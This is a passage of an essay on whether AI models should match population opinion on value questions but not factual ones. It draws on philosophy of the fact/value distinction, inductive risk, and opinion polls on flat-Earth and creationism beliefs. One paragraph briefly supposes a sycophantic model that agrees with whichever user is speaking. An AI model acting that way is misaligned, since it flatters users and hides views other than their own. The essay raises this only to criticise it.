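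Their scheme has a second stage that seems more useful for questions of fact. However the issue was labelled, annotators read each answer sentence by sentence and fail it if any sentence contains a false fact or a fabricated example. An answer about immigration can defend any of several policies but can't invent a crime figure to do so. Applied to a matched model, the check would constrain the claims supporting each position but not the mix of positions, so mislabelling an issue would do less damage.

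Wagner and Abend want a stronger restriction. They hold that a misinformed population "should not be mimicked", and they would not have an assistant sample its answers on value questions either, because a single sampled answer hides the other views. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, give another reason to doubt that matching helps individual users, even on value questions. Suppose 70% of users favour a policy, 30% oppose it, and a model agrees with whoever is talking. Its answers match the population perfectly, but no user hears a view other than their own.

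### Matching only in simulations

If a model matches a population only when the output is labelled as a simulation, nobody has to sort questions of value from questions of fact. A reader who knows that the respondents are simulated has no reason to take a false answer about arthritis as medical advice.

Sorensen and colleagues come close to this position, since they mostly have simulations and surveys in mind. But they also include systems that "interface with" a population, which could cover much more than simulation, and they don't rule out other uses.

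The label has to stay attached to the simulated answer, which is hard to guarantee once someone copies the answer into an article or web page. The rule also doesn't specify how an ordinary assistant should treat questions about justice or public policy. A developer who wants that assistant to reflect the range of human opinion still has to decide on which questions it should do so.

### Tests for sorting questions

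The simplest test of whether a question is one of value is whether anyone can check the answer. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) contrasts mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer and developers can reward a model for getting it right, with political deliberation on climate policy, healthcare reform, migration or bioethics, which it describes as having no verifiable answer. People disagree on these matters because they have different values and frame the problem differently. The test works for arithmetic and for ultimate values, but it is less clear for the many questions that someone could check in principle but nobody has settled. Sorting whole topics also classes the measurable parts of climate policy, such as how much a tax would cut emissions, as unverifiable.

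Another approach is to rely on trusted publishers. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) collected 20,871 claims reviewed by fact-checking organisations that had signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, which assesses its members every year for fairness and openness about sources and funding. They left out claims without a clear true or false verdict and asked three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model whether each remaining claim was true. Because most of these claims were false, they averaged the accuracy on true claims and on false ones, so that guessing would score 0.5. The smallest model scored 0.51 and the largest 0.80.

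In effect, this treats a question as factual if a certified fact-checker has given a verdict on it. Fact-checkers choose claims that are in dispute but checkable, so they seldom rule on pure questions of value. Even so, 32% of the claims had verdicts that Bashlovkina and colleagues couldn't reduce to true or false, because the claims were misleading, partly true, satirical or out of date. The status of a claim can also change. The researchers note that whether something cured COVID-19 was controversial in 2020 and much less so later.

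Schools have faced the same problem for longer, since teachers have to decide when to give pupils an answer and when to leave a question open. In 2008 the philosopher of education Michael Hand defended what he calls the epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial only if people can reasonably hold contrary views on it. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) restates this as a rule about persuasion. Teachers should try to convince pupils of what is known to be true and correct what is known to be false. If a claim is a live option but not known to be true, they should explain it without trying to persuade pupils of it.

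Hand mainly objects to treating a question as controversial whenever people disagree about it, which would make the Holocaust controversial because a few people deny it. He argues that if teachers stayed neutral wherever people disagree, pupils would learn that agreement, not evidence, justifies a belief. A model matched to a population would apply the same standard, because its answers would reflect how many people hold each view.

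Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, doubt that a teacher's neutrality leads pupils to think a question has no right answer. Pupils don't conclude this when a teacher withholds the answer to a mathematics problem, because they understand that they are supposed to find it. This argument is weaker for an assistant, whose users generally ask because they want the answer. Warnick and Spencer Smith prefer "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher endorses the most reasonable view, explains why, and invites pupils to challenge it.

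The epistemic criterion can treat moral questions as settled, as well as factual ones. In *A Theory of Moral Education*, Hand argues that some basic moral standards, including prohibitions on killing and theft, are so well justified that schools should teach them as settled, while many others remain open. Under this test, a developer would stop matching the population on whether theft is wrong, as well as on the shape of the Earth. In *Revisited* (2026), Hand surveys the objections to the criterion and argues that one of them, which he calls the value worry, fails.

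Tillson leaves it to experts to judge what reason requires. He would have teachers treat the orthodox view among relevant experts as settled, because few lay people, including teachers, can assess the evidence on climate or vaccines for themselves. He compares consensus to doing a long sum and growing more confident in the result as others reach it independently. He concedes that climate scientists largely work together, so their agreement is less independent than the comparison implies. As with correlated votes, this makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it still counts as evidence.

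Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who study how schools teach politics, defend a rival test for some political questions. Under their politically authentic criterion, a question is open if it is being debated in politics, for instance in elections, legislatures or courts.

### Five questions under each test

The tests agree on the easiest question and diverge on the others. Some of the entries below are open to argument.

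| Question | Verifiability | Fact-checkers' verdicts | Epistemic criterion | Expert consensus | Politically authentic criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth round? | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Did humans evolve from earlier species? | Settled, unless only direct observation counts | Settled | Settled | Settled | Open where politicians contest it |
| Does the death penalty deter murder? | Checkable but unanswered | Often no clear verdict | Open | Depends on which experts | Open where the penalty is in dispute |
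| Is the death penalty just? | Open | No verdict | Probably open | Open | Open where the penalty is in dispute |
| Should vaccination be compulsory? | Open | No verdict | Open | Settled on much of the medicine, open on compulsion | Open |

Tests based on evidence and tests based on disagreement give opposite results on evolution. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disputes between experts and a large part of the public from disputes among experts. Evolution belongs to the first category. Sorensen and colleagues' popularity clause would make denying evolution a reasonable answer wherever enough people deny it.

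The deterrent effect of the death penalty is the most difficult case for a rule that matches the public on values but not on facts. Whether executions prevent murders is an empirical question, but researchers disagree about the answer. Most criminologists doubt the effect, while some economists have published estimates that show one. If "factual" means checkable in principle, the model should give the single correct answer, but nobody knows what it is. If "open" means unsettled, the model may match the public, and it will then tell some users that the death penalty deters murder and others that it doesn't, in both cases with more confidence than the evidence allows. An accurate reply would say that researchers disagree and explain why. Unsettled questions of fact therefore need their own treatment, and a test that only separates settled questions from open ones will treat them like questions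 of justice.

The question of whether the death penalty is just counts as open under nearly every test, but for different reasons. A verificationist would call it open because no observation could decide it. Under Hand's criterion, it is open only as long as neither side has a decisive argument, so a philosopher who thought one side had such an argument would call it settled. Under Chen and colleagues' scheme, the classification could vary by region, since a country whose law and public opinion both reject execution might count as having a consensus.

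Compulsory vaccination is a mixed question that combines empirical claims with a value judgment, and by every test it is open as a whole. But fact-checkers can rule on the claim that vaccines cause autism, which some people give as their reason for opposing compulsion. A model that matches the public's reasons as well as its conclusions on the whole question will repeat that claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that people in such disputes disagree partly about which facts matter, so even a reply with no false statements may favour one side through the facts it includes.

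### The cost of sorting a question wrongly

If a developer treats a settled fact as a matter of opinion, a model matched to the population will give some users a false answer. The harm depends on the consequences of the false belief. Tillson gives the example of a doctor who knows that smoking causes cancer but never tells a patient, because the patient never asked. He calls claims like this momentous, and argues that leaving pupils mistaken about them would be immoral as well as bad teaching. He defends the epistemic criterion only for momentous claims.

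The opposite mistake, treating a matter of opinion as a fact, leads the model to give every user the same side of a contested question, whereas matching errors vary across users. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand, warns that teachers risk indoctrinating pupils when they take a controversial standard to be uncontroversial. Tillson likewise worries about closing off reasonable alternatives that may turn out to be true. An assistant with a hundred million users would have far more influence than one mistaken teacher.

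A developer who is unsure how to classify a question can compare the two costs. Let $s$ be the probability that the question has a settled answer, $A$ the cost of treating a settled question as open, and $B$ the cost of treating an open question as settled. Giving a single answer has the lower expected cost when $sA > (1-s)B$, that is, when

$$s > \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

If wrongly closing a question is as bad as wrongly leaving it open, the threshold is one half. If wrongly leaving a health question open is nine times as bad as wrongly closing it, a 10% chance that the answer is settled is enough to justify stating it. If wrongly closing a moral question is four times as bad as wrongly leaving it open, the developer needs to be 80% sure that the answer is settled. One threshold for all subjects would therefore work badly, though people will disagree about how bad each mistake is, since that is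 partly a question of value.

The harm from misclassifying a question also depends on how the model answers questions it treats as open. The harm is high when the model samples one position and asserts it. A reply that lays out the positions and the evidence for each does less harm, since a user who asks about smoking would at least see the evidence.

### Who decides what is settled

Every test that relies on evidence needs someone to certify the result, and every candidate has made mistakes. Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledge that trusted publishers make mistakes, and they draw trusted source alignment as a region that extends slightly beyond the truth. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of whether models ignore unreliable documents, puts encyclopedias and respected news organisations in its most trustworthy tier but calls any source's trustworthiness subjective and dependent on context.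 *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares models' trust in news outlets with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades them. It treats those ratings as one contested professional standard centred on the English-speaking world, not as ground truth.

Experts can also be slow to agree. Tillson grants that Darwin's views on natural selection were knowledge even though they may have divided the scientific community at first. A model that followed expert consensus at the time would have treated the question as open. Tillson accepts this delay because a teacher who only passes on what others have found has no reliable way to recognise the next Darwin before the experts do.

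Public reason liberals in political philosophy raise a more basic objection. They would limit what schools teach as true to what politically reasonable citizens can accept, whatever the evidence. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies that this position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when it tries to avoid them. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) applies a related idea to AI systems. It asks for policies of belief formation that nobody who shares the goal of cooperative, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject, rather than conclusions dictated from a privileged standpoint. Agreement may be easier on methods than on particular facts, but a flat-Earther can reject the methods too, and someone has to judge whether that rejection is reasonable.

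Graded confidence answers part of the objection. Tillson, criticising soft-directive teaching, says it would be absurd to give pupils the same confidence about how the dinosaurs died as about whether they existed. A model could likewise say almost without reservation that dinosaurs existed, say with somewhat less confidence that an asteroid killed them, and revise either claim as the evidence changed. Graded confidence also reduces the damage when experts are wrong. If 80% of a field's consensus claims turn out to be right, a model that asserts them all with certainty has an average Brier score of 0.20, while one that gives each a probability of 80% scores 0.16 (lower is better).

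Someone still has to choose the field, estimate its track record and notice when only one school in the discipline supports a claim. Graded confidence also helps much less with value questions. Better evidence could confirm or correct an 80% probability that the death penalty deters murder. But an 80% probability that the death penalty is unjust makes sense only if there are moral facts, and philosophers disagree about whether there are.

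## Why facts and values are hard to separate

Any rule for matching a population on values but not on facts must distinguish the two. Philosophers usually trace the distinction to David Hume, who argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the general form of this claim, now called Hume's Law, which is that any non-trivial valid argument for an evaluative conclusion has an evaluative premise, stated or unstated. For example, the fact that a drug kills one patient in a thousand does not entail that doctors should stop prescribing it. That conclusion also requires a premise about the risks doctors may impose.

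A developer might take this to mean that evidence should settle the first premise and the population's views should settle the second. That works only if someone can tell which premises are factual.

### The dispute over the dichotomy

Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that Hume's law, which says that one cannot infer an "ought" from an "is", was never purely a point of logic. One can infer "you ought to help" from "it would be good for you to help and bad for you not to". Nobody counts this as a counterexample, because the premise is already evaluative, but readers know that from its meaning, not its form. Hume's law therefore depends on a prior account of what a fact is.

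Hume thought that ideas represent things by resembling them, so a fact is something a person can have a sense impression of. People can see an apple, but they have no impression of the wrongness of ingratitude, only a feeling of blame when they consider the circumstances. Putnam points out that Hume used the same argument against causation, since nobody has an impression of one event making another happen. Many philosophers who credit Hume with showing that there are no ethical facts reject his argument about causes.

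The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, rebuilt the division on a different basis. They held that a meaningful statement is either true by definition or testable by observation. Ethical statements seemed to be neither, and Rudolf Carnap, a leading member, called them nonsense. But scientific terms such as "electron" and "bacterium" were also a problem, because nobody could define them in terms of what an observer sees unaided. By 1938 Carnap had conceded that a theory can include such terms without defining them by observations, provided that the theory as a whole helps to predict experience. Putnam concludes that this concession destroyed the original basis for the division. If observations don't test sentences one at a time, the lack of a separate test for a sentence doesn't show that it isn't factual.

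Putnam adds that science itself depends on values. Scientists choose between theories partly for simplicity and coherence, and they can't show that simple, coherent theories are more often true without using the same standards to judge the historical record. He grants that these values differ from ethical ones, which limits what his argument shows about factual questions. A preference for simple theories doesn't make it a matter of opinion whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis. The failure of the positivists' test also doesn't give ethics the same standing as physics, because failed predictions can correct a theory of electrons, and it is much less clear what could correct a theory of justice.

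Putnam rejects a dichotomy between facts and values, which would put every statement on one side or the other. He keeps a distinction that is useful in some contexts and has unclear cases, as the distinction between chemical and non-chemical statements does. Matching a population's answers only on questions of value requires something closer to the dichotomy. For each question, the software either samples from the public's answers or doesn't, so a developer has to classify the unclear cases too. The developer could treat those cases separately, but that would give up the simple rule.

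The dispute also affects whether matching is appropriate on questions that everyone agrees are about values. If Carnap was right, there is no truth about justice, so matching does not make a model less truthful about it. Putnam thinks that value judgments can be warranted or unwarranted and that people can improve them by argument. He complains that calling something a value judgment is in practice a "discussion-stopper". On his view, answering a question about justice in proportion to popular opinion has much the same fault as answering a medical question that way. Hume expected well-informed people who had learned to think impartially to feel the same approval and disapproval, so a model built on his theory would match those people, not the general public.

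### Words that describe and evaluate

Putnam's main evidence against the fact/value dichotomy is the word "cruel", which can both describe and evaluate. A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising him, while a historian who calls a Roman emperor cruel may simply be describing how he ruled. Philosophers call such concepts thick, a label Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate things without describing them in much detail.

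The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that "cruel" combines a description, something like "causes deep suffering", with condemnation. Putnam argues that nobody can state the descriptive part without using "cruel" or a synonym, and he gives counterexamples to Hare's version. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without normally being cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to keep them from fulfilling their talent may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain.

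John McDowell argued that the descriptive and evaluative parts of concepts like cruelty can't be separated. If they could, an outsider could learn the descriptive part alone and then predict which new actions a community would call cruel, without understanding why its members care. McDowell thought this was impossible.

In *From Thick to Thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) accept that the outsider would fail but deny that this shows the concept is inseparable. The argument assumes that the descriptive part determines exactly which things the word covers, but they say it may only narrow the range. On their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means that it is good and that it has certain unspecified properties, concerning how it divides things up, that make any distribution with them good. This tells an outsider that only distributions can be just in this sense. To know which ones are, the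 outsider also has to know what makes a distribution good, which is an evaluation. Yet the analysis uses only the thin concept "good" and plain description.

On one account, the description of some thick words includes an evaluation. A courageous act, on this account, involves accepting harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than the harm, so nobody can apply the word without a view of which goals are good.

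Their reply seems sound as an answer to McDowell, and others doubt the argument from thick concepts on different grounds. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects the distinction but is suspicious of drawing such a strong conclusion from the uncontroversial premise that people use thick concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers also disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a word's meaning. People who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to call someone chaste, but equally reluctant to say she isn't or to ask whether she is. This suggests that the approval comes with using the word and is not part of what the sentence asserts. An assistant that answers yes or no to "Was she chaste?" therefore appears to accept the outlook behind the question, and may do better to describe the conduct in neutral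 words.

"Safe" fits Elstein and Hurka's pattern well. To call something safe is roughly to say that its risks of harm are acceptable, because of features such as their size or who bears them. The word concerns risk, so being cheap or beautiful does not make a bridge safe. But measuring the risk cannot settle whether the bridge is safe until someone decides how much risk is acceptable, and for whom. Separating the descriptive part of the word from the evaluative part shows a developer roughly where a value judgment is needed.

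### The cost of being wrong

It is fairly easy to see why facts and values are hard to separate in a claim that something is "safe," because the word's meaning includes a value. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that values also enter when scientists accept hypotheses with no evaluative words in them. He starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

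If accepting a false hypothesis does harm $a$ and rejecting a true one does harm $b$, a scientist should accept the hypothesis once its probability exceeds $a/(a+b)$. A developer can compare harms in the same way to decide whether to treat a question as settled. If shipping defective buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, the manufacturer should accept a batch once the probability that it is sound exceeds 0.8. If approving a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the probability that the drug is harmless must exceed 0.999. Equally strong evidence can therefore justify accepting the buckles and rejecting the drug.

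Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". He argued that a value judgment can help decide how much evidence is enough, but is not itself evidence. For example, the cost of banning a chemical has no bearing on whether the chemical causes cancer. So inductive risk gives no reason to let the public's beliefs decide what a model asserts about cancer, though it leaves room for the public's view of which mistakes are worse to affect how much evidence is enough.

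### Jeffrey's answer and the replies to it

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to inoculate children and a vet wants to inoculate pet monkeys. Suppose the batch has a 0.99 probability of being clean, but the physician needs at least 0.999 and the vet needs only 0.9. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is clean, this misleads the physician, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet throws away usable vaccine. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for people with less at stake. If the scientist instead reports the probability of 0.99, the physician can decline the batch and the vet can use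 it.

Rudner had anticipated this answer. To report that the probability is 0.99, he wrote, is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, which requires another judgment about whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than any others. But he admitted that this was one of the weightiest objections to his view, whose difficulties "may be fatal". He named other difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly given evidence supports a hypothesis. Physics textbooks also list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

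Jeffrey's reply doesn't quite explain what a scientist does by publishing a figure. Having a degree of belief may not involve accepting anything, but publishing 0.99 means deciding to stop testing and let other people rely on the number. Still, a mistaken probability usually does less damage than a mistaken verdict. If the right figure was 0.97, neither the physician nor the vet would have acted differently. A wrong probability misleads only people whose threshold for acting lies between the reported figure and the right one, whereas a verdict imposes one threshold on everybody. In *Values in Science*, Douglas similarly judges that probabilities may reduce Rudner's problem but don't eliminate it.

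Douglas's earlier paper, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raises a more damaging objection to Jeffrey, because it concerns choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. It discusses experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some of the unexposed animals develop cancer too, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between the groups counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces more false negatives, in which a harmful chemical looks harmless, while a laxer one produces more false positives, which may lead regulators to restrict a harmless chemical. Reducing both kinds of error takes a better experiment, such as one with more animals. Researchers face similar choices when they classify ambiguous data and pick background assumptions.

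The people who use the results rarely see these choices, so they can't adjust for them as Jeffrey's physician adjusts for a probability. Douglas argues that scientists therefore have to consider the foreseeable consequences of error themselves. She adds that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, which gives scientists a responsibility they can't pass on to whoever applies the results.

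### What a model should report

On Rudner's account, a model that gives verdicts applies a threshold even if its developer has not chosen one. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models, unlike people, make judgments without considering the consequences of error, because they only estimate which words are likely to come next. That describes a pretrained model better than an assistant whose developer has rewarded and penalised its answers. Kalai and colleagues, for example, propose a grading rule that deducts points for mistakes. Choosing the size of the deduction requires the kind of value judgment Rudner described, and using the same deduction for film trivia and drug doses would be hard to defend.

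Jeffrey's position favours a model that reports probabilities. He also allowed that a scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use. Few scientists can do this, and a textbook gives every reader the same advice, but an assistant can ask whether the vaccine is for a child or a monkey and advise accordingly.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a predictor estimates probabilities and a separate check can compare an estimated risk with a threshold, allowing a conservative margin for error. The value judgment then lies in the threshold and the margin, where outsiders can inspect it. It would be reasonable to consult a population about these choices, for example by asking how many false alarms people would tolerate to prevent one serious accident. That is quite different from asking them how likely the accident is.

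If Douglas is right, a bare probability is not enough. When a model puts the chance that a chemical causes cancer at 0.3, that figure depends on the statistical standards researchers chose in the studies it learned from, and the model should mention any choice that greatly affects the figure. The wording of the answer matters too. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An assistant has the same problem when it turns 0.3 into "unlikely" for a worried user, who may conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

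A model matched to a population's survey answers follows none of these policies. One person may call a chemical dangerous because she estimates the risk at 1% and considers that too high, while another may call it dangerous because he wrongly estimates the risk at 40%. The survey records the same answer from both, and the model reproduces that answer without the risk estimates or standards behind it.

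### Is nuclear power safe?

"Is nuclear power safe?" combines almost everything that makes such questions hard, but parts of it are measurable. Researchers can estimate deaths from accidents, mining and pollution per unit of electricity, and published estimates generally put nuclear power far below coal and close to wind and solar. Accident records give a rough frequency of serious failures. Engineers can measure the volume and radioactivity of the waste and model how quickly a buried store would leak, although nobody can check predictions for the next ten thousand years against results. It would be a mistake for a language model to match its answers on any of these to public opinion, because people's beliefs about the death rate don't change it.

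Even the measurable claims depend on definitions. The world's nuclear plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). If a serious accident means a large release of radiation, there have been two, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, or one for every 10,000 reactor-years. If it means a commercial reactor's core melting, even partly, there have been at least five, because three melted at Fukushima and one partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. That is one for every 4,000 reactor-years. With about 400 reactors in operation, the first rate implies a serious accident every 25 years on average, and the second implies one every 10 years.

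Both figures would be uncertain even with agreed definitions, because two events are very little data. The usual 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times it. Newer reactor designs may also differ from the ones that failed.

Counting the deaths involves similar choices. Japanese authorities attribute more than two thousand deaths to the Fukushima evacuation and its after-effects, and one to radiation. Depending on how one assigns causes, the evacuation deaths could be attributed to nuclear power, to the earthquake and tsunami, or to officials who may have moved frail people unnecessarily. The choice of comparison also matters, since nuclear power looks very safe beside coal but much less remarkable beside solar power or using less electricity.

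Surveys can show what most people mean when they ask whether a power source is safe, and a model can use that to interpret the question. It should still answer under a stated definition rather than sample from the definitions people use, because sampling would give users different figures without showing them why.

The last step is to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and people who agree on every number can still disagree about that. Suppose one source of electricity kills 100 people every year, and another kills nobody in most years but 5,000 in one year of each century, which averages 50 a year. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will prefer the second, but someone who thinks a disaster that empties a region is worse than the same number of scattered deaths may prefer the first. Others will consider whether the people at risk agreed to it, or how much weight to give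 people who will live near the waste in a thousand years.

Matching the distribution of public opinion could make sense for judgments about whether a risk is acceptable, particularly in a simulated survey. But a poll that asks whether nuclear power is safe mixes those judgments with beliefs about the facts. Suppose 55 people in 100 say it is unsafe, but 25 of them greatly overestimate the death rate and would accept the risk if they knew the true figure. Only the other 30 reject the risk itself. A model that gave "unsafe" as the public's value judgment in 55% of its answers would therefore repeat a factual error. Correct information might also lead some people who answered "safe" to change their minds. Estimating how many people would call it unsafe after correction requires a study that shows them the evidence before they answer, and researchers would still have to decide which evidence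 to show.

Someone also has to choose whose judgment to match. People living near a proposed plant, the whole country that would use its electricity, and people downwind in neighbouring countries may give different answers, and future generations can't be asked.

Splitting the question leaves other problems. Nobody has a neutral list of its parts, because including the risk that nuclear material ends up in weapons, or the carbon emissions that reactors avoid, favours one side. The factual parts also contain judgments of the kind Douglas describes. Regulators usually assume that the extra cancer risk from radiation is proportional to the dose, even at very low doses, partly because they consider underestimating the risk worse than overestimating it. And a user who wanted a yes or no gets several figures and has to make a choice. A model could reasonably say that nuclear power is among the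 safest large sources of electricity by deaths per unit of electricity, and that whether its rare accidents are acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to catastrophes.

### Four reasons people disagree

The nuclear example shows why disagreement is a poor guide to what a model should say. People may disagree because the evidence is incomplete, or because they dispute a definition, dispute who has the authority to decide, or hold different values.

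The evidence on the effects of very small radiation doses is incomplete. Any extra cancers are too few to detect among the many that occur anyway, so estimates of Chernobyl's eventual deaths run from a few thousand to tens of thousands, depending largely on what researchers assume about low doses and which people they count. There is a correct answer, and better evidence would bring people closer to it. An assistant should give the range, explain why the estimates differ and say which have better support. Public opinion adds almost nothing, because most people have no information about low doses that the researchers lack.

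People can disagree about a definition even when they agree on the evidence. Astronomers agreed about Pluto's size and orbit in 2006 when they voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded it. In such cases, it is useful to reply with the facts and the answer under each definition. One way to check whether a dispute is only about a definition is to restate the claim without the disputed word and see whether anyone still disagrees. For example, someone who counts three melted reactors at Fukushima and someone who counts one accident will find that they agree about what happened.

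The test also shows when an apparent dispute over a word is about values. Elstein and Hurka imagine one person who says that a just distribution gives everyone an equal share and another who says that it rewards merit. They would still disagree without the word "just", because each thinks the other's distribution is worse, so they share a concept of justice but have different values. The test isn't always decisive. A utilitarian might say that the just distribution is the one that produces the most happiness. Elstein and Hurka think there may be no settled answer to whether the utilitarian is offering a rival theory of justice or abandoning the idea.

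Borders are the clearest case of disputed authority. Two governments may claim the same territory and agree about who polices it, the terms of the treaties and when the armies arrived. They disagree about whose decision counts, and neither more measurement nor a better definition will resolve that. An assistant can say who controls the territory, who claims it and which states or courts recognise each claim. These statements are true whichever side one supports. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies this approach generally, recording a contested claim as a statement that some agent asserts it, which is true or false whatever the status of the claim. Matching a model's answers to the distribution of opinion in a population would be particularly misleading here. A model matched to one country's public might say almost every time that the territory belongs to that country,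 and someone who sampled its answers repeatedly would conclude that the matter was settled.

Attribution also suits disputed values, but it leaves more out. A list of who approves of the death penalty doesn't help a person decide whether to approve of it, and the same paper concedes that its system isn't guaranteed to reach moral truth, if there is such a thing. A better reply gives the considerations on each side and the facts that would matter to each. It can also report what share of the public holds each view, as information about the public. Of the four disputes, the one over values is the only one in which a population's answers might themselves be what should be represented.

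A model that treats incomplete evidence as a difference of values tells the user that opinions differ about a vaccine's side effects, when it should give an estimate and its margin of error. If it makes the opposite mistake and treats a difference of values as incomplete evidence, it suggests that another study will settle whether a country should build reactors. People also confuse the two in their own views. An opponent of a nuclear plant may argue about accident rates when no rate would change her mind, and asking her what rate would change it is a quick way to find out. If a survey asks her only for the accident rate, researchers can't tell whether her answer is an estimate or an expression of opposition.

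## Survey evidence on what polls of factual belief measure

A developer who wants a model to match a population needs data on what people in that population believe, and on most subjects only polls supply it. But a poll records only which option people pick. Someone may pick a false answer because she believes it, because she is guessing, or because she takes the question as asking whose side she is on. These cases look the same in the results, and a model trained to match the results would state the false answers as fact in every case.

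### The flat-Earth figure

Wagner and Abend's 80, 10 and 10% split for the shape of the Earth comes from *Conspiracy vs. Science*, a 2022 report by the sociologist Lawrence Hamilton, published by the Carsey School of Public Policy. Its data come from the summer and autumn of 2021, when 1,134 American adults read nine statements online, including "The Earth is flat, not round", and said whether they agreed, disagreed or were unsure. About 10% agreed, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

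Hamilton chose respondents to resemble the country in age, gender, race, education and party, and screened out people who rushed or agreed with incompatible statements. He mixed false claims with established facts. 12% of respondents agreed that NASA astronauts did not land on the Moon, and 83% agreed that the Earth revolves around the Sun.

Leger's *Many U.S. Adults Believe in Various Conspiracy Theories* (2023) similarly puts belief in a flat Earth at 9%. Hamilton (2025) repeated some of his questions with more than 1,000 people and found only minor shifts since 2021, mostly towards conspiracy claims and away from science. The flat-Earth share therefore seems fairly stable, but that doesn't show how many people believe the claim, since a steady rate of careless answers could also produce a stable share.

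Small changes to a question can affect poll results more than the passage of time. A badly worded YouGov poll of 8,215 people in 2018 led to headlines that a third of Millennials thought the Earth was flat. Hamilton's survey puts the figure at 18%. In 2021 he found that 9% agreed that COVID-19 vaccinations implant tracking microchips and 19% were unsure. That July, 20% said in an *Economist*/YouGov poll that a similar claim was true or probably true. Some who chose "probably true" would presumably have told Hamilton they were unsure.

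### Human origins

Gallup has asked Americans about human origins since 1982. For the latest round, Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2024), interviewers telephoned 1,024 adults in May 2024 and asked which of three statements came closest to their views. Thirty-seven percent chose the creationist statement, that God made humans "pretty much in their present form" no more than about 10,000 years ago. Another 34% chose the statement that humans developed over millions of years from less advanced forms of life, with God guiding the process, and 24% chose the statement that humans developed this way but God had no part in it. The remaining 5% gave another answer or no opinion.

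The creationist share was 47% in 1999, and the share who give God no part in human origins has since risen from 9% to 24%. A model matched to polls from the late 1990s would therefore misrepresent Americans today. Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* also reports two majorities in the same results, the 71% who think God had some role and the 58% who think humans evolved. People who believe in guided evolution belong to both.

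A newer poll, Research Co.'s *Creationism in the United States* (2026), offered Americans a choice between evolution and creation, with "definitely" and "probably" versions of each and a not-sure option. In July 2026, 29% said that God definitely created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years, and 10% said he probably did. Another 14% were not sure, which leaves about 47% for evolution. The creationist total of 39% is close to Gallup's, but fewer people accepted evolution and many more were unsure.

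The two polls differ sharply on how creationism varies with age. Gallup found little variation, from 35% of adults under 35 to 38% of those aged 55 and over, while Research Co. found a rise from 29% to 57% across the same groups. Chance may explain part of the gap, since Gallup reached only 175 people under 35. But it reached 592 people aged 55 and over, so the 19-point difference in that group needs another explanation. Although the polls have similar national results, they would give a developer very different targets for a model meant to represent older Americans.

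Question order may also matter. Pew Research Center (2015) cautioned that in its 2005 and 2006 polls a question about belief in God came before the one on evolution and may have influenced the answers. In 2018 Pew compared a two-question format with a single question. When it first asked whether humans had evolved or had always existed in their present form, and asked about God's role only afterwards, 31% chose the present form. When a single question included the option that God had guided evolution, only 18% chose the present form. Many religious respondents apparently accept evolution but don't want to give an answer that seems to leave God out.

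### Quizzes on basic science

The General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, includes a science quiz. The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, publishes the results in its Science and Engineering Indicators. The board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020) gives results for each question up to 2018. That year, 72% of 1,175 adults knew that the Earth goes around the Sun, 50% knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses, and 46% knew that electrons are smaller than atoms. On two questions asked of only some respondents, 49% said humans developed from earlier species of animals and 38% said the universe began with a huge explosion.

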